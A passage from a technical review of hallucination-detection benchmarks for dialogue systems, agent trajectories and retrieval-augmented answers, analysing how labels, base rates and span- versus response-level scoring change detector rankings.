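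The labels behind that table come from BEGIN, a benchmark of 12,288 machine-written responses. Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems*, generated them with four dialogue models, training each model on each of the three datasets. Annotators saw a passage of knowledge, the previous turn and the response, and chose one of three labels:

- Fully attributable: the passage supports all the information in the response.
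- Not attributable: the response contains at least some information that the passage does not support, even if it is true. The instructions explicitly include personal stories and opinions.
- Generic: the response is too vague to convey anything new, such as "Hello there!".

Three people judged each response, and the majority decided its label. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.7. Of the responses, 70.1% were not attributable, 23.5% were fully attributable and 6.4% were generic. In a pilot, the researchers tried to separate unsupported additions from contradictions and off-topic remarks, but the boundaries were hard to define and annotate, so they used one broad label instead.

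Annotators saw only one earlier turn, so a biography of Roald Dahl recited from the passage would count as fully attributable even if the system had told the user three turns earlier that it had never heard of him.

BEGIN mainly tests automatic measures of faithfulness, and they did badly. The best classifier had an average F1 of 45.9 out of 100 across the three labels. Many measures relied on wording shared between the response and the source passage. In one example, the passage mentions that Ringo Starr and George Carlin narrated *Thomas the Tank Engine* and gives some facts about Pokémon. The model replied that Starr created Pokémon and Carlin directed it. A measure based on word overlap rewards this reply because all the names are in the passage. On average, unsupported responses that copied long phrases scored higher than supported ones that paraphrased. Dziri and colleagues found this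 by sorting the responses by how much they copied, since the labels do not identify the misleading words.

For FaithDial, workers applied BEGIN's labels to the answers in Wizard of Wikipedia and rewrote the 84.7% that failed. When new workers checked 500 of the edited answers, they judged 94.4% faithful, compared with 20.9% of the originals.

Dziri and colleagues also had workers rewrite "uncooperative" replies, which are faithful but do not respond to what the user asked. In the table's breakdown, 8.5% of the Wizard of Wikipedia replies were uncooperative. The passage supports every word of these replies, so, as with omissions, only a label on the whole reply can record the problem.

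Labeling tokens by comparing each original answer with its edited version would mark some supported words as hallucinated, because workers had to paraphrase the passage rather than copy from it. In the surfing conversation, the original answer takes the phrase "forward face of a moving wave" straight from the passage, but the edited answer rewords it. The changed words also included supported ones when Liu and colleagues had people rewrite answers.

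### Sentences that make no factual claim

Under both definitions, one sentence about enjoying a hobby makes the whole reply unfaithful. Kamei, Shiono and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Response Generation Not Requiring Factual Judgment*, object that opinions and feelings help keep a conversation going. In one of their examples, the speaker says that web development is fun, then correctly reports from the supplied text that Facebook announced React Fiber. The original label for the whole reply is "hallucination" because of the first sentence.

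They propose removing sentences that need no fact-checking before a detector judges the rest. To build training data, they split replies into sentences and had three crowdworkers classify each one:

| Kind of sentence | Share of 1,317 sentences | Needs a fact check |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement, disagreement or feedback | 10.7% | no |
| Suggestions or advice | 8.4% | no |
| Opinions, feelings or personal experience | 41.0% | no |
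| Objective information | 39.9% | yes |

About 60% of the sentences would skip the detector. A fine-tuned Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters correctly decided whether to exempt a sentence for 88.3% of the test sentences. GPT-4, without training for the task, was right for 57.7%, slightly worse than exempting every sentence (58.0%).

According to the crowdworkers' labels, 8.5% of the sentences that the fine-tuned model exempted contained objective information. A detector placed after this filter would not check those claims.

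The exempt categories also include some risky sentences. In one that crowdworkers classified as personal experience, the speaker says their lower back pain usually gets better within a few weeks of taking it easy. A chatbot that says this is making up an experience, and a user could take it as medical advice. Crowdworkers also classified a sentence as subjective although it contains the checkable claim that "bamboo is the fastest growing plant in the world". A single sentence can mix an opinion with a factual claim, so exempting whole sentences seems too coarse. Annotators could instead mark only the claim about bamboo.

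An invented hobby may be harmless in a companion chatbot that plays an openly fictional character, but FaithDial's rule is safer for a system that people consult for information.

### The dialogue part of HaluEval

In *HaluEval*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT write the errors. They took 10,000 conversations from OpenDialKG, the dataset of human chats behind FADE, and gave ChatGPT the supplied knowledge, the conversation and the true reply. They asked it for a plausible but false version of the reply, made in one of three ways borrowed from Das and colleagues. ChatGPT wrote two candidates for each reply, one from a single prompt and one after receiving the instructions over several messages. They then had ChatGPT choose the better candidate, to make the errors hard to spot.

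The benchmark then shows a model either the true reply or the false one and asks for "Yes" or "No". ChatGPT was right 72.4% of the time. Li and colleagues point out that more than half of the hallucinations it missed were swaps to a similar entity. However, those swaps make up 83% of the dataset. If about half of each kind appeared in the test, the miss rates were roughly as follows:

| How ChatGPT altered the reply | Samples | Missed | Estimated miss rate |
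|---|---|---|---|
| Similar entity | 8,330 | 465 | 11% |
| Dissimilar entity | 1,196 | 344 | 58% |
| Dissimilar entity of another type | 474 | 82 | 35% |

ChatGPT therefore caught the similar swaps most often, whereas in FADE, similar replacements from outside the graph were the hardest to detect. The reason for this difference isn't clear from the counts.

Only 891 of ChatGPT's approximately 2,760 wrong answers were missed hallucinations. The other 1,870 or so must be false alarms, so ChatGPT wrongly flagged more than a third of the true replies.

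The standard prompt omits the supplied knowledge and instructs the model to use its world knowledge, so it tests factuality more than faithfulness. Adding knowledge retrieved from Wikipedia raised accuracy only to 73.8%.

### Verdicts, locations and rationales in HalluDial

Luo, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *HalluDial*, a benchmark of 146,856 samples, each with a verdict, the location of any hallucination and a written rationale. They call it "dialogue-level", but each verdict applies to one response in the context of its conversation.

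The samples come from 18,357 turns in FaithDial, with eight responses for each turn:

| Source of the response | Responses | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| Five language models replying normally | 91,785 | 21,706 |
| GPT-4, told to make a factuality error | 18,357 | 18,357 |
| GPT-4, told to make a faithfulness error | 18,357 | 18,357 |
| FaithDial's edited answer | 18,357 | 0 |
| Total | 146,856 | 58,420 |

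For the normal replies, GPT-4 received the knowledge, the conversation, the response and FaithDial's clean answer. It then judged whether the response was hallucinated, located any error and explained it. For the deliberate errors, GPT-4 generated the false reply, the error's location and the rationale together. Deliberate errors make up 63% of the hallucinated samples, so the benchmark mainly tests deliberately generated errors.

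The clean labels also contain errors. FaithDial's validation sample suggests that 5.6% of its edited answers still contain a hallucination. At that rate, about 1,000 responses in the fourth row are wrongly labeled clean.

Luo and colleagues trained a model called HalluJudge on this data. Its verdicts on the test set had a macro F1 of 84.9 (80.1 for hallucinated responses and 89.8 for clean ones), far above the score of about 29 from flagging every response as hallucinated.

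However, HalluJudge was trained to reproduce GPT-4's labels. When the same version of GPT-4 was tested as an ordinary detector, it agreed with those labels on only 79.5% of the test samples, with a macro F1 of 76.4. This may be because it no longer had the clean answer it was given when labelling. HalluJudge's higher score is therefore weak evidence that it recognizes hallucinations better than GPT-4 does.

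Luo and colleagues scored locations and rationales on 3,200 random test samples, treating the two as one piece of text. They compared each model's text with the reference using ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that sequence has $\ell$ words and the two texts have $m$ and $n$ words, the score, in its common form, is

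$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2\ell}{m+n}.$$

HalluJudge scored 77.4 on a scale of 0 to 100. This number cannot be compared with its macro F1 of 84.9, because one measures shared wording and the other counts correct decisions. ROUGE-L can also reward the wrong location. Suppose the reference is "The Time Machine is not supported by the knowledge":

| Hypothetical output | Right location? | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
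| "Roald Dahl is not supported by the knowledge" | no | 71 |
| "The triples never mention The Time Machine" | yes | 38 |

Results on the other similarity measures were mixed. HalluJudge scored higher than the labelling version of GPT-4 on ROUGE-L (77.4 to 72.4) but lower on BLEU-4 (32.1 to 40.0), which counts shared phrases. Human ratings are more informative. Three annotators judged whether the locations and explanations were reasonable and accurate, and gave HalluJudge 93.7 and GPT-4 89.4. But these ratings combine the two, so a good explanation could compensate for a vague location. Scoring the location separately, as a span, would allow a direct comparison with token-level detectors.

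### One label for a whole conversation

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) label complete conversations in *DiaHalu*. They had two copies of ChatGPT or GPT-4 talk to each other for six to ten rounds, and corrected the simulated user's side in the two domains meant to resemble real use. Researchers in linguistics and language processing then annotated all 1,103 conversations and recorded the type and location of each hallucination, with an explanation.

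Some of the hallucination types depend on other turns. "Incoherence" includes contradictions between turns, and "overreliance" means the model trusts a false premise from the conversation. The other types are factual errors, irrelevant remarks and reasoning errors.

Longer conversations have more chances to include a hallucination. DiaHalu's conversations average 6.9 rounds, and 43.2% of them contain a hallucination. If every round had the same independent chance of containing one, that chance would be about 8%. Conversation-level rates should therefore never be compared with single-response rates without adjusting for length.

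GPT-4's F1 on the conversations was 50.1, lower than the 60.3 it would have scored by flagging every conversation. It was usually right when it flagged a conversation (75.2 precision), but it missed more than 60% of the hallucinated ones. Asking it to reason first raised its F1 only to 53.3.

*Temporal Graph Network* (Rathore, Aneesh and Singh, 2026) represents a DiaHalu conversation as a graph with one node for each turn. Links join consecutive turns and turns that mention the same entity. A small neural network passes information along the links, combines the turns into one vector and predicts the type of hallucination, if any.

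Its best version was 62.2% accurate at detecting whether a conversation contained a hallucination, against 43.4% for an earlier graph-based method. This comparison is less impressive than it looks because the earlier method's accuracy and F1 (60.3) are almost exactly what flagging every conversation would give, and calling every conversation clean would be about 57% accurate. The new detector's F1 was slightly lower than the earlier method's, at 58.4.

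The version with both kinds of link also had an F1 of 2 on incoherence and 0 on irrelevance, although links between turns should help most with contradictions. Both types are rare in DiaHalu, so the network had few examples to learn from.

The network gives each turn a weight, which could roughly indicate where a hallucination occurs. In one correct prediction, the network gave the highest weight to the turn with the false claim. In another conversation, it gave the highest weight to a turn about an invented professor's achievements but still classified the conversation as factual. Rathore and colleagues discuss individual examples but do not measure how well the weights match the hallucination locations recorded in DiaHalu.

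In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) tested models in conversations that start from 950 questions about law, research, medicine and coding. Even the best setup they tested, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, had a hallucination rate of about 30%. They also note that early mistakes lead to more mistakes as the conversation grows. When this happens, a developer needs to find the first mistake, but neither a verdict on the whole conversation nor a count of bad turns identifies it.

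### True statements in the wrong procedure

A conversation can fail without containing a false statement. *DIALFORK* (Burdisso, Villatoro-Tello and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "procedural hallucination" for cases where an agent departs from the process it should follow while each of its turns remains plausible. As with omissions, a token-level detector may have nothing to mark.

The paper describes the intended process as $\mathcal{W} = (\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \delta, \mathcal{O})$, where $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of steps, $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions the agent can take, and $\mathcal{O}$ is the agent's goal. The rule $\delta$ determines the next step from the current step and the user's input. Each of the four error types changes a different part of $\mathcal{W}$. In the paper's example, a user named Mark wants to view an apartment and has given his name, so the agent should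 now ask which apartment he means.

| Error type | What changes | What the agent does instead |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow identity corruption | it follows another task's procedure | starts an apartment search and asks about his budget |
| Step selection policy corruption | it skips, repeats or reorders steps | announces that the viewing is booked |
| Goal replacement | it pursues another goal | suggests co-living |
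| Conflicting system constraints | an extra goal sometimes overrides the real one | asks him to confirm his name |

The categories partly overlap with factual errors. "Your viewing is booked" is also false if no booking exists, and a detector with access to the booking system could mark those words. But asking Mark to confirm his name makes no false claim.

The benchmark extends the idea of planted errors from words to turns. Burdisso and colleagues start from STAR, a dataset that includes a workflow for each of 24 tasks and the instructions given to its human role-players. They generate the dialogues in three steps:

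1. Two copies of Gemma 4 31B, an open model, play the agent and the user. The agent follows the workflow, which produces a correct dialogue with $T$ agent turns.
2. The program picks four evenly spaced fork points, $t_k = 1 + \text{round}((k-1)T/4)$ for $k = 1, \dots, 4$. With eight agent turns, the forks are at turns 1, 3, 5 and 7.
3. It runs the conversation again with the same random seed, which reproduces the opening turns apart from minor rewordings. Just before the fork turn, it adds a hidden instruction that makes the agent commit one type of error from then on.

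Four types at four positions give 16 forks for each of 2,134 correct dialogues. With the originals included, the total is 36,278.

Thirty people checked 428 of the conversations, which came from five tasks, and rated how well each followed the procedure before learning how it had been made. Correct dialogues averaged 94 out of 100. For the three types other than conflicting constraints, dialogues with the latest forks averaged 58 and those with the earliest averaged 14. When told which instruction the program had injected, people confirmed it in 91% of forks. They also wrongly confirmed 8% of the false instructions that the researchers attached to correct dialogues.

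People placed the start of the injected behaviour exactly at the fork in 67% of cases and within one agent turn of it in 77%. They disagreed with the gold location in a third of cases even though turns, unlike spans, have clear boundaries. One reason may be that the gold label marks when the instruction enters the conversation, and the instruction's effect may not show until later.

### Finding the first bad turn

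In the hardest version of the task, a detector reads one turn at a time and must raise an alarm as soon as the conversation leaves the procedure. Burdisso and colleagues built simple detectors that group turns with similar functions, turning each dialogue into a sequence of group numbers. The detectors learn from correct dialogues how likely each group is to follow the previous two, then flag the first turn whose probability falls below a threshold.

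They also asked general language models to find the first bad turn in a complete dialogue, with and without the workflow.

| Detector | Information available | Average distance from the fork, in turns | Forked dialogues flagged | Correct dialogues flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always names the first turn | none | 5.64 | 100% | 100% |
| Improbable transition | turns so far | 1.98 | 93.9% | 12.5% |
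| – weighted by confidence in the grouping | turns so far | 1.94 | 94.8% | 16.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | whole dialogue | 5.85 | 73.3% | 9.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | whole dialogue | 4.50 | 80.6% | 18.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | whole dialogue and workflow | 2.10 | 93.0% | 30.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | whole dialogue and workflow | 1.83 | 93.9% | 21.1% |

The distance counts both speakers' turns, so a distance of two is about one agent turn. It presumably covers only flagged dialogues, since the detector picks out no turn in the others. Gemma's distance of 5.85 without the workflow therefore leaves out the 27% of forks that it missed.

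Detecting procedural errors requires a reference to check against, just as detecting unfaithful words requires a source. Giving Llama the workflow reduced the average distance from 4.50 to 1.83 turns. Without it, Llama had to guess which steps the procedure required. The simple detectors did about as well without a written workflow, but they had learned the normal order of steps from correct dialogues by the same generator.

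Conflicting constraints were the hardest errors to locate. The weighted detector was off by 3.94 turns on them, compared with 0.92 for goal replacement. An agent with an occasional competing goal may behave normally for several turns after the fork, which is consistent with the larger error.

False alarms would be a serious problem in a deployed system. DialFork has 16 bad dialogues for every good one, but a deployed agent should produce far fewer bad ones. If 2% of its conversations went wrong, only about 11% of the weighted detector's alarms would be correct. Burdisso and colleagues set the thresholds to flag about 5% of the good dialogues used for training, but the false alarm rate on new dialogues was two to three times as high.

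Separating the turns also helped when the task was to give a pair of conversations a single score. Burdisso and colleagues tested whether distance measures could rank forks by how early they left the correct dialogue, with 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for chance. Measures that turned each whole conversation into one vector scored between 0.52 and 0.75, depending on the model that produced the vectors. Measures that matched individual turns and averaged the results scored between 0.81 and 0.85.

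### Whole trajectories and first faulty turns in HaluCheck

HaluAgent, part of the HaluCheck benchmark, tests detectors on agent trajectories, which are full records of an agent's conversation with the user, its plans, its calls to outside tools and the results. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) started from existing trajectories and had language models plant an error in one turn, then adjust the later turns to match. The agent might invent a premise while planning, pass the wrong input to a tool, or misreport what the tool returned. In one of their illustrations, a user asks for a flight from London to Paris. The agent's first error is to search for flights to Berlin, which leads it to present the result as a flight to Paris two turns later.

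On the English test set, Gemini 3.1 Pro was 72.3% accurate at judging whole trajectories and 76.2% accurate at identifying the first faulty turn. It would be wrong to conclude that locating the error is easier than noticing it, because the two percentages cover different trajectories:

- Verdict accuracy covers every trajectory, clean or hallucinated. An answer of "uncertain" earns half a point.
- First-turn accuracy covers only hallucinated trajectories that the model has already flagged correctly. Those it missed do not count.

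The two percentages do not determine how often Gemini both flagged a hallucinated trajectory and found the right turn, which a developer would probably want to know. If half the trajectories are hallucinated, as the balanced test set suggests, an accuracy of 72.3% is possible with a recall anywhere between about 45% and 100%. Gemini could then have done both for between about a third and about three quarters of the hallucinated trajectories.

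The Chinese results show that first-turn accuracy can be misleading by itself. Qwen3-30B-A3B had the highest first-turn accuracy of all 14 models, at 68.1%, but its verdicts were only 46.1% accurate, which is worse than chance. Gemini had the most accurate verdicts, at 64.6%, and a first-turn accuracy of 54.9%. A model that flags only the most obvious errors can score well on first-turn accuracy because it never has to locate the difficult ones.

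Results on the planted errors also don't reliably predict results on real ones. Qiu and colleagues tested the same 14 models on 693 English trajectories with natural errors. Across models, recall on these trajectories correlated strongly with recall on HaluAgent (0.87), but verdict accuracy correlated only weakly (0.17).

A breakdown by type of error gives these averages across models:

| Planted error | Trajectories flagged | First faulty turn found | Found, as a share of flagged |
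|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 82.4% | 51.4% | 62% |
| Misread result | 83.9% | 51.6% | 62% |
| Planning | 73.3% | 45.5% | 62% |

The figures in the third column are well below the first-turn accuracies in the main results, which average about 63% over both languages. This is probably because the breakdown counts missed trajectories as failures, since dividing by the share flagged brings the figures back to 62%. Qiu and colleagues conclude that planning errors are especially hard for models to locate. If the breakdown does count misses as failures, planning errors are harder to detect, but models locate the ones they detect about as often as they do for other types.

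## Benchmarks that score the same detectors at both levels

Token-level and utterance-level detection are easier to compare when the same detector has scores for both on the same texts. The benchmarks that allow this mostly use document-based answers rather than conversations. This section reports F1, precision and recall on a scale of 0 to 1.

### RAGTruth and LettuceDetect

In 2024, Niu and colleagues tested several detectors on 2,700 RAGTruth responses, 900 for each of three tasks (question answering, news summarization and data-to-text). They calculated response-level F1 by counting responses and span-level F1 by counting the characters shared by the detector's spans and the annotators' spans. Their best detector was Llama-2-13B, which they had trained on other RAGTruth responses to write out the hallucinated spans.

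Kovács and Recski (2025) trained a much smaller model, LettuceDetect, on the same data. It is a token-level detector with the usual threshold of 0.5. The base version has 150 million parameters and the large version 396 million.

| Detector | Level | Question answering | Data-to-text | Summaries | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging every response | response | 0.302 | 0.783 | 0.370 | 0.518 |
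| GPT-3.5 Turbo, prompted | response | 0.308 | 0.774 | 0.371 | 0.529 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, prompted | response | 0.456 | 0.783 | 0.476 | 0.634 |
| Llama-2-13B, trained | response | 0.682 | 0.881 | 0.591 | 0.787 |
| LettuceDetect-Base | response | 0.655 | 0.879 | 0.505 | 0.761 |
| LettuceDetect-Large | response | 0.702 | 0.885 | 0.597 | 0.792 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, prompted | span | 0.121 | 0.146 | 0.103 | 0.128 |
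| GPT-4 Turbo, prompted | span | 0.326 | 0.282 | 0.241 | 0.283 |
| Llama-2-13B, trained | span | 0.582 | 0.535 | 0.388 | 0.527 |
| LettuceDetect-Base | span | 0.615 | 0.574 | 0.367 | 0.554 |
| LettuceDetect-Large | span | 0.644 | 0.600 | 0.446 | 0.589 |

The first row follows from the published recall figures, which imply that 943 of the 2,700 responses are hallucinated (18% in question answering, 64% in data-to-text and 23% in summarization). GPT-3.5 Turbo did little better than a detector that flags every response. On data-to-text, GPT-4 Turbo had a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share of hallucinated responses, which means it flagged every response. Its response F1 of 0.783 on that task is therefore no evidence that it can tell hallucinated responses from the others.

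Data-to-text looks like the easiest task at the response level, but question answering has the best span scores. Most of this disagreement comes from the base rate, the share of responses that contain hallucinations. On question answering, LettuceDetect-Large's response F1 covers 57% of the distance between the F1 from flagging every response and a perfect score, compared with 47% on data-to-text and 36% on summaries. The tasks fall in the same order by span score.

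The ranking of detectors also depends on the level. Llama-2-13B scores higher than LettuceDetect-Base on responses (0.787 to 0.761) but lower on spans (0.527 to 0.554). Llama-2-13B found 761 of the hallucinated responses and LettuceDetect-Base found 712, but LettuceDetect-Base covered slightly more of the hallucinated text. The span difference is small, and Kovács and Recski had to write their own scoring program because Niu and colleagues had not published theirs. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (Yamada and Arase, 2026) gives the same span scores for LettuceDetect on question answering and summaries but does not rescore Llama-2-13B.

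LettuceDetect's successor shows a similar reversal. In *Beyond Document Grounding*, Kovács, He and colleagues (2026) trained a two-billion-parameter model to write out hallucinated spans, and counted a response as flagged if the model marked at least one. On RAGTruth, the model scored higher than LettuceDetect-Large on response F1 (0.818 vs. 0.792) but slightly lower on span F1 (0.574 vs. 0.589). The paper's comparison with earlier RAGTruth systems includes only the response scores, so a reader could easily mistake the new model for an improvement at both levels.

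A detector can get different scores even at the response level, depending on how the scores are combined across tasks. *Leveraging Low-Level Symbolic Competences for Unsupervised Grounding in Hallucination Detection* (Vukovic, Lin and colleagues, 2026) averages the three task scores instead of counting all responses together. This lowers LettuceDetect-Large's overall response F1 from 0.792 to 0.728, although the detector flags the same responses.

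Very different detectors can also have nearly identical response-level results. In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a newly trained Llama-2-13B flagged 916 of the 2,700 responses, 740 of them correctly. LettuceDetect-Large flagged 915, 736 of them correctly, as calculated from its precision and recall.

### Good verdicts with poor spans

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RT4CHART*, found a much larger reversal on RAGTruth++, a set of 408 RAGTruth responses with new labels. Their detector, RT4CHART, uses a language model to split a response into claims and check each one, first against overlapping chunks of the source and then against the whole source. One unsupported claim flags the response, and the program traces that claim back to the text it came from. They also tried using a single prompt to get the hallucinated spans directly from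 the same model, GPT-4o mini.

| Detector on RAGTruth++ | Response F1 | Span F1 |
|---|---|---|
| RT4CHART | 0.776 | 0.404 |
| GPT-4o mini, single prompt | 0.727 | 0.081 |
| LettuceDetect | 0.371 | 0.235 |

The single prompt has nearly twice LettuceDetect's response F1 but about a third of its span F1. Splitting the response into claims raises response F1 by only 0.05 but span F1 fivefold, so a developer who looked only at response scores might miss how much it helps locate errors.

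LettuceDetect scored much lower on the new labels. Reannotation had raised the number of marked spans in these 408 responses from 86 to 865, and LettuceDetect was trained on annotations in the older, sparser style. At the response level, its precision was 0.921 and its recall was 0.233.

Yu and colleagues also relabeled nearly the whole RAGTruth test set. Two of the researchers reviewed the 1,546 responses where a language model's output conflicted with the original labels. On the new labels, RT4CHART had a response F1 of 0.845 and a span F1 of 0.475, compared with 0.681 and 0.419 for LettuceDetect. Yu and colleagues report that the relabeling increased the number of hallucinated responses by a factor of 1.68, to about 59% of the set, so flagging every response would give a response F1 of about 0.74. LettuceDetect scored below that, despite a precision of 0.907. The relabeling may favor RT4CHART,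 because a language model determined which labels the researchers reviewed and RT4CHART also relies on a language model.

Results on code show even more clearly that response scores can mislead. Kovács and colleagues planted small errors, such as a method name that doesn't exist, in correct answers to programming requests. About half the answers contained errors, so flagging every answer would give a response F1 of 0.67. LettuceDetect-Large, which had been trained only on ordinary text, had a response F1 of 0.684 and a span F1 of 0.172. MiniCheck, a detector that judges whether a source supports a statement, had a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.50, the same as flagging every answer. The new model trained on code had a response F1 of 0.835 and a span F1 of 0.602.

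### SHAM-Bench

Huang and Lane's SHAM-Bench (October 2026) compares seven detection methods on 6,461 examples from six human-annotated datasets. The examples cover six tasks: summarization, machine translation, biographies, data-to-text, and question answering with and without a supplied source. Huang and Lane used GPT-5 to retrieve source text for datasets that had none.

These benchmarks score detectors on both words and sentences. A sentence counts as hallucinated if any marked span overlaps it, so the sentence score doesn't depend on the span's exact boundaries. It still differs from a response-level score because the detector has to identify which sentences in a long answer are hallucinated.

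| Method | What it outputs | Span F1 | Sentence F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B trained on RAGTruth | spans | 0.518 | 0.638 |
| GPT-5-mini, prompted, with reasoning | spans | 0.498 | 0.691 |
| LettuceDetect-Large | token labels | 0.482 | 0.638 |
| FAVA, trained on planted errors | spans | 0.381 | 0.540 |
| ModernBERT trained on PsiloQA | token labels | 0.239 | 0.484 |
| MiniCheck | sentence labels | – | 0.632 |
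| AlignScore | sentence labels | – | 0.595 |

The detector trained on RAGTruth has the best span score, and GPT-5-mini has the best sentence score. Automatically optimizing GPT-5-mini's prompt raised its sentence F1 to 0.705 and left its span F1 almost unchanged at 0.497.

Across all translations, scoring by sentence instead of by span raised GPT-5-mini's F1 by 0.32 and the RAGTruth detector's by 0.11. GPT-5-mini gains more because it often notices an error but marks different words from the annotators. One patent translation has "attached plug" instead of "attachment socket" and "uphill slopes" instead of "lift-off ramps". GPT-5-mini's span F1 on it was 0.08 and its sentence F1 was 1. Judging by these scores, the annotators marked two words and GPT-5-mini marked 24, with one word in common. Since much of the translation is wrong, the low span score may be due to flaws in the annotation as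 well as in the detector.

The change of leader also depends on how Huang and Lane combine the tasks. Each task counts equally in the overall score, so 152 biographies count as much as 3,640 summaries. If every example counted equally, LettuceDetect would lead at both levels, with about 0.56 on spans and 0.71 on sentences. But that weighting is also biased, because 41% of the examples come from RAGTruth, which LettuceDetect was trained on. On the three tasks that RAGTruth doesn't cover, GPT-5-mini beat both RAGTruth-trained detectors at both levels.

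GPT-5-mini was also the most consistent method, with a standard deviation of 0.07 in its span scores across tasks, compared with 0.19 for the RAGTruth detector and 0.21 for LettuceDetect. For a kind of text no detector was trained on, this consistency is probably more useful than a lead of 0.02 in the overall score.

### How SHAM-Bench scores clean responses

LettuceDetect-Large's span score on RAGTruth's question answering is 0.644 when computed from pooled counts and 0.833 in SHAM-Bench, which averages over responses. The gap depends on how SHAM-Bench scores clean responses, meaning those with no hallucinations. Huang and Lane do not state their rule, but it can be worked out from their tables. On RAGTruth's three tasks, the PsiloQA detector's sentence-level recall was 0.18, 0.64 and 0.23, which are also the shares of test responses that contain hallucinations. The two would match if the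 detector found nearly every hallucinated sentence, flagged something in nearly every clean response, and got zero for each clean response it flagged.

The opposite case is OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, with an optimized prompt. On data-to-text, its precision, recall and F1 were all 0.36, the same as the share of clean responses. A detector that flagged nothing would get this result if every clean response then scored 1. Together, the two cases indicate that SHAM-Bench scores a clean response 1 if the detector flags nothing in it and 0 otherwise.

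Under this rule, flagging nothing is a surprisingly strong baseline when most responses are clean:

| Span F1 in SHAM-Bench | Question answering | Data-to-text | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging nothing (approximate) | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.77 |
| Llama-2-13B trained on RAGTruth | 0.865 | 0.654 | 0.835 |
| LettuceDetect-Large | 0.833 | 0.614 | 0.695 |
| FAVA | 0.695 | 0.243 | 0.761 |
| GPT-5-mini, with reasoning | 0.603 | 0.528 | 0.541 |
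| ModernBERT trained on PsiloQA | 0.072 | 0.089 | 0.053 |

LettuceDetect's 0.833 is barely above the score a detector would get by marking nothing, and GPT-5-mini's 0.603 is well below it. GPT-5-mini's low score means that it marked something in many clean responses, not that it is useless for question answering.

The original LettuceDetect results show that most of the 0.833 comes from clean answers. In that test, the detector left 678 of the 740 clean answers unflagged, which alone would contribute 0.753 to an average over all 900 answers. The remaining 0.080 corresponds to an average F1 of about 0.45 on the 160 hallucinated answers, which is a more realistic estimate of how well the detector locates errors.

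The same calculation fails for summaries. LettuceDetect flagged nothing in 632 clean summaries in the original test, and these alone would contribute 0.702, slightly more than its entire SHAM-Bench score of 0.695. It must have flagged more clean summaries in Huang and Lane's test, perhaps because they formatted the input differently. Averaging therefore explains most, but not all, of the discrepancy between the papers.

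Averaging may also explain another reversal. LettuceDetect-Large has a higher pooled span F1 than Llama-2-13B on all three RAGTruth tasks, but Llama-2-13B scores higher on all three in SHAM-Bench. Both rankings compare span scores, so the change of unit can't explain this reversal.

The rule for clean responses also affects conclusions about reasoning. Huang and Lane report that reasoning before answering helped every prompted model on every task. Overall, it raised Qwen3-4B's span F1 from 0.298 to 0.442, but most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms on clean responses. On the Zhou summaries, few of which are clean, the model's score fell from 0.413 to 0.385, and it also fell slightly on translations and biographies. Reasoning seems to have made this model more cautious about flagging words rather than better at finding the hallucinated ones.

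### Training base rates

A trained detector tends to reproduce the share of hallucinations in its training data. Huang and Lane compared the share of words each detector flagged with the share of hallucinated words in its training set. RAGTruth's training summaries contain few hallucinated words, and the detector trained on them flagged few words everywhere, even on FaithBench and the Zhou summaries, where hallucinations are more common. The PsiloQA detector, trained almost entirely on hallucinated examples, has the opposite bias.

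The two detectors therefore trade places depending on the test set:

| Span F1 | RAGTruth summaries | Zhou summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on RAGTruth | 0.835 | 0.357 |
| Trained on PsiloQA | 0.053 | 0.547 |

Neither column is strong evidence of which detector understands the source better. The PsiloQA detector has the highest sentence F1 of any method on the Zhou summaries, at 0.906, but flagging every sentence would score about 0.91, because these summaries are mostly single sentences and 91% are hallucinated.

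Balancing the training data doesn't solve the problem, because a detector trained on equal numbers of clean and hallucinated responses would greatly overestimate the error rate of a chatbot that rarely hallucinates. Huang and Lane recommend including enough examples of rare errors while preserving, or explicitly modeling, the rate expected in use. The rate varies even within RAGTruth. For question answering, Yamada and Arase report that 8.6% of characters are hallucinated in their training portion and 5.4% in the test set. For summaries, the shares are nearly equal, at 3.0% and 2.9%.

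### Spans that GPT-5-mini missed

Huang and Lane also examined how GPT-5-mini, with reasoning, lost points on span detection. Its predictions overlapped 7,542 of the 10,066 annotated spans, or 74.9%. Predictions that were too long had an average of 23 extra words, and those that were too short missed an average of 31. Differences of that size lower span F1 considerably, even when the detector has found the error.

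The 74.9% comes from a generous measure, since one shared word counts as an overlap and flagging every word would score 100%. It shows that GPT-5-mini often flagged at least part of an error, but not that it located errors precisely.

GPT-5.4 then sorted the 2,524 spans with no overlap:

| Category | Share of missed spans |
|---|---|
| Labelling error | 64% |
| Overgeneralization | 14% |
| Unsupported detail | 11% |
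| Misattribution | 7% |
| Subjective language | 3% |

If GPT-5.4 identified the labelling errors correctly, about 1,600 of the annotated spans should not count against the detector. Excluding them would raise GPT-5-mini's overlap rate from 75% to 89%.

The 64% figure is open to doubt because no person checked the classifications. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5-mini come from the same company and may make similar mistakes, in which case GPT-5.4 would tend not to count the spans that GPT-5-mini overlooked as real misses. The category is also broad, covering reasonable inferences from the source, duplicate spans, stray fragments, and errors that the detector found but marked elsewhere in the response. Some of these are disagreements about how strict to be rather than mistakes by the annotators.

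However, the reannotation of RAGTruth suggests that the original labels also leave many hallucinations unmarked. Both kinds of labeling error lower a good detector's span scores, because flagging an unmarked hallucination counts as a false alarm and not flagging a wrongly marked span counts as a miss.

### Factual errors in HaluText

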